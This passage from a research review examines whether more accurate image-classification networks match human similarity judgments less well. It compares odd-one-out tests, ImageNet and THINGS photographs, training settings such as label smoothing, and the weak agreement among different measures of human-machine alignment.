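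Researchers could run a first version of this experiment without training any new networks. Gokce and Schrimpf have released their networks, including matching sets trained on ImageNet and on ecoset, which has only slightly more pictures. The perceptual similarity score doesn't depend on a network's classes, so they could calculate it for both sets of networks and check whether more accurate ecoset networks score lower.

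## Does the decline depend on the images and measures used to test humanlikeness?

The decline depends much more on the choice of measure than on the choice of images. When researchers ask people which objects are similar, more accurate networks do not match people's answers better, and some match them worse. The results are much the same for ImageNet photographs as for other photographs. But the measures of humanlikeness agree so little with each other that a decline on one is weak evidence of a decline on the others.

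### Similarity judgments on different photographs

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the format of the odd-one-out task explained the near-zero correlation (0.099) between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people on the THINGS photographs. They built a version in which category labels, rather than people's choices, determined the correct answer. Two of the three pictures came from the same broad category of CIFAR-100 and the third from another. On 50,000 such trios, ImageNet accuracy predicted success well (r = 0.70). More accurate networks are better at sorting pictures into categories, but this does not help them match people when the three objects all belong to different categories.

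The team then compared the same networks with two other sets of human judgments. For each set, 20 people had arranged pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together. One set used 118 photographs from ImageNet, and the other used 144 photographs of 48 kinds of object. On both sets, accuracy was unrelated to agreement with people among networks trained on ImageNet. Among models trained on images paired with text, more accurate ones tended to agree less with people on both sets, as they had on THINGS. For similarity judgments, the presence or absence of a decline therefore did not depend on whether the test photographs came from ImageNet.

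The kinds of object in the pictures matter more. When Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the THINGS trios by what made two of the objects similar, some ResNets trained only on ImageNet did best on trios involving vehicles, and image-text models were among the worst. For one group of animal trios, the ImageNet networks did worst. A test with many vehicles could therefore rank networks differently from a test with many animals, wherever the photographs came from.

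### A decline hidden in the average

Humanlikeness declines with accuracy among ordinary ImageNet classifiers, even though the overall correlation is weak. This decline appears in the scores Muttenthaler and colleagues published for a second version of the test. For each network, they fitted a linear transformation that reweights and mixes the network's features to best predict people's choices, then tested it on objects left out of the fitting. This raised most scores, but their correlation with ImageNet accuracy was still only 0.222.

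The table compares two copies of each of three designs after this transformation. The first copy of each design comes from the group that Kornblith and colleagues retrained with uniform settings.

| Design | ImageNet accuracy, uniform settings | Odd-one-out accuracy | ImageNet accuracy, other public copy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.6% | 56.0% | 81.9% | 52.1% |
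| ResNet-152 | 79.3% | 56.0% | 82.3% | 50.7% |

The second copies are more accurate but less humanlike, and humanlikeness falls most in the largest network. EfficientNets, with ImageNet accuracies of 78% to 84%, score only 49% to 52% on the odd-one-out task. ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out score have a correlation of −0.62 across the 24 standard classifiers above 75% on ImageNet, a set that excludes vision transformers and experimental versions of ResNet-50.

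However, the decline seems to come from how engineers trained some of the networks rather than from higher accuracy. The 16 networks trained with uniform settings all have odd-one-out scores between 55.0% and 56.1%, although their ImageNet accuracies range from 71.7% to 80.8%. The most accurate of them, NASNet-Large, is almost exactly as accurate as the second ResNet-50, but its odd-one-out score is two points higher.

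Label smoothing shows how large such an effect can be. Before any transformation, a ResNet-50 trained with the usual loss scored 76.9% on ImageNet and 50.9% on the odd-one-out task. With label smoothing, the same design scored 77.6% on ImageNet but only 45.8% on the odd-one-out task. Another change to the loss raised both scores, to 77.9% and 52.8%. If engineers chose settings like label smoothing because they add a fraction of a point on ImageNet, the decline would be partly due to ImageNet's use as a benchmark, rather than to its photographs and labels.

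### Judgments of ImageNet's own photographs

In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) collected similarity judgments for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In each of 384,277 trials, a person saw one photograph surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Each trial yields 13 comparisons showing which of two photographs the person found more similar to the central one, and random guessing would match half of them.

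ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 agreed with people on 75.2%, 75.0% and 75.2% of the comparisons, so agreement barely varied within that family. Xception and two Inception networks, which are generally more accurate on ImageNet, agreed on only 65% to 67%. A statistical model that Roads and Love fitted to the human judgments agreed on 80.7%, though the fitting gave it an advantage. Roads and Love conclude that newer networks classify better without matching people's similarity judgments better.

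The gap between the ResNets and the Inception-like networks resembles the gap in the original Brain-Score data and probably has the same explanation. When Kornblith and colleagues trained Inception designs with the same settings as ResNets, the two kinds of network matched people's odd-one-out choices almost equally well. The low scores in Roads and Love's comparison may therefore come from label smoothing and similar settings, although Roads and Love did not test this.

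People's choices also depend on what else they can see. Roads and Love point out that a beer bottle can seem similar to cigarettes, because both are age-restricted, or to a soft drink. Most comparisons with networks treat the similarity of two pictures as fixed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that three models matched 59% to 60% of people's choices when the comparison ignored the other pictures in the trial, and 67% to 69% when it took them into account. That difference is larger than most differences between ImageNet classifiers.

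The decline measured with similarity judgments is therefore not confined to ImageNet images, and neither is the decline measured with the perceptual similarity score or the Brain-Score recordings. The decline measured with feature importance maps could still be confined to ImageNet images.

### Different questions about the same photographs

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) kept ImageNet as the source of the pictures but varied the question. They showed trios of photographs to 473 people. To stop dogs and birds from dominating, they grouped ImageNet's classes into 717 broader categories and sampled evenly from those. Some trios came from three different categories, some from a single category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another.

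The table gives the share of trios on which each model agreed with the majority of people. The three vision transformers, from small to large, were trained on ImageNet. The two Gemini models are general-purpose Google systems that handle text and images. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would give 33%.

| | Three categories | One category | Two categories |
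|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40% | 51% | 92% |
| ViT-B | 36% | 46% | 89% |
| ViT-L | 35% | 41% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 59% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| One person | 62% | 66% | 89% |

Larger transformers matched people less well on the first two kinds of trio but not on the third. Testing only trios with two categories would have shown no decline, while testing only trios from a single category would have shown a steep one. Larger transformers were also less humanlike on the THINGS photographs, falling from 39.3% to 34.8%, so this decline is not limited to ImageNet pictures either.

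These results concern model size, and larger models aren't always more accurate. In the 2022 list, a large vision transformer trained only on ImageNet was less accurate than a medium-sized one (75.1% against 77.7%). The Gemini results also count against a general decline in humanlikeness as models become more capable, since the stronger model matched people better on all three kinds of trio. However, two models are too few to establish a trend.

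The larger transformers could still learn to match people. In 2024, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a large image-text model to human choices on THINGS, used it to generate artificial judgments about ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned other networks to reproduce them. ViT-L then had the highest score on trios with three categories, 68.6%. A linear transformation was not enough, since it left ViT-L at 44.4% on THINGS and ViT-S at 50.0%. The fine-tuning result shows that size doesn't prevent a network from acquiring humanlike structure, but not that the structure was already there, because fine-tuning taught the networks something new.

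The choice of test question also affects whether ImageNet looks like a bad training set. The 2024 study compared four designs trained on either ImageNet or ecoset. The paper concludes that ecoset networks are worse in most settings, but in its published scores each dataset did better in six of the twelve comparisons. Ecoset did better for three of the four designs on trios with three categories, and ImageNet did better for three of the four on trios with two. On the two-category trios, ResNet-50 scored 91.9% when trained on ImageNet and 63.9% when trained on ecoset. Networks trained on ImageNet had an advantage on those trios because they had already learned to separate the classes being tested.

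### How far the measures agree

*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 measures of humanlikeness across 80 networks and found that the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. The two networks with the best overall Brain-Scores at the time ranked 71st and 75th on the neural part of the benchmark. Their high behavioural scores put them at the top overall.

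Ahlert and colleagues could add odd-one-out accuracy and agreement with the ClickMe maps for 42 networks. Odd-one-out accuracy was more closely related to similarity with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than to other measures of behaviour. This is surprising because V1 responds mainly to simple features such as edges. Agreement with the ClickMe maps, the measure with the steepest decline, did not correlate significantly with any other measure. But the researchers used a very strict significance threshold to allow for the many comparisons. With 42 networks, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.49 to pass it, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

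A correlation of about 0.2 between two measures of humanlikeness is too weak to infer one measure's trend from the other's. If the first measure has a correlation of −0.6 with accuracy, the formula for comparing measures puts the second measure's correlation with accuracy anywhere between −0.90 and 0.66. Among the same networks, humanlikeness could therefore fall steeply on one measure and rise steeply on the other as accuracy rises.

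Some of the disagreement may be noise. If a measure's reliability is the correlation between its scores and those from a repeat of the same test, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Two measures with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at only 0.5 even if they captured the same quality. With those reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.198 would mean a true correlation of about 0.4, which is still too low to treat the measures as interchangeable.

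Newer models show the same disagreement on tests that don't come from ImageNet. Athreya and Malladi scored their 45 models on four tasks, including silhouettes, objects from THINGS and the colours used in charts. Correlations between the rankings from different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Among the models that only process images, DINOv2 was the most humanlike at judging which colour was the odd one out but average with objects. CLIP led on objects and was unremarkable on colours.

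Fitting a model to human data before scoring it can make an unsuitable network look humanlike, which could hide or exaggerate a decline. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether odd-one-out scores identify the right model after a linear transformation. They fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices and used one of them to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show. They then fitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices and checked which predicted them best. Even with millions of trials, the network that had generated the choices predicted them best less than 80% of the time, and the errors favoured some networks over others. Neural predictivity also depends on fitted weights, so small differences between networks on that measure should be interpreted with similar caution, although Avitan and Golan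 simulated only behaviour.

### When networks are too close to rank

Error consistency has a different weakness, because it depends on a limited number of mistakes. Klein and colleagues estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing trials at random from the original data and recalculating the score. In their simulations, 400 trials gave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues.

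That comparison averaged many sets of trials, which makes its final scores more precise. Even so, no network's interval was separate from its neighbours'. The overall ranking was fairly stable. When Klein and colleagues resampled the data, about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order on average. In the Brain-Score version of the test, a CLIP model was clearly first, but any of the top ten could have been second. In this analysis, people still agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people.

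Random errors partly cancel across dozens of networks, so the overall trend can be real even when no two neighbouring networks can be ranked. The trend along the frontier is less reliable because it depends on the highest of several noisy scores, which chance has often raised.

Klein and colleagues also interpret κ using a hypothetical model that copies whether a person is right or wrong on a certain share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. κ equals the copied share if the model and the person are equally accurate. It also equals that share, whatever the model's accuracy, if the person is right exactly half the time, so the team recommends pictures of this difficulty for comparing models of different accuracy. Their practical advice is to use at least 1,000 trials per observer and aim for accuracies of around 75%.

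Accurate models still face a limit on harder pictures. If people are right half the time and a model is right 90% of the time, the model can have copied at most a fifth of their results, and κ cannot exceed 0.2. The difficulty of the test pictures can therefore produce a decline by itself. This may be why Geirhos and colleagues found that κ rose with accuracy for silhouettes but fell for ordinary ImageNet photographs, which are much easier for networks. Any other collection of easy photographs might give the same result.

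### What disagreement implies about ImageNet

The evidence supports the claim that the decline is confined to certain measures much more strongly than the claim that it is confined to ImageNet pictures. Feature importance maps and the perceptual similarity score show a decline, but error consistency rises weakly with accuracy across Athreya and Malladi's models. Odd-one-out accuracy stays flat or falls, depending on how the networks were trained. More accurate networks are therefore not less humanlike in general.

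But the disagreement between measures doesn't show that ImageNet is the cause. Capable networks might come to separate categories more like people do while diverging from them in which parts of a picture they use, whatever data they learned from. ImageNet could also produce this disagreement, if its labels and photographs distorted some features of a network and left others intact. Colin and colleagues treat the regions a model uses, its broad similarity judgments and its finer visual judgments as separate kinds of alignment with people.

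To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the pictures without changing the measure. They could have people play ClickMe with the THINGS photographs and compare the resulting feature importance maps with those of the networks that Fel and colleagues tested. If the decline disappeared, the reason might be that the pictures were unfamiliar to the networks, so researchers would also need to check that the networks still recognise the objects. People have already made millions of odd-one-out judgments about the same photographs. Comparing the networks with those judgments would show whether networks that rely on different parts of an object than people do also differ from people in which objects they treat as similar.
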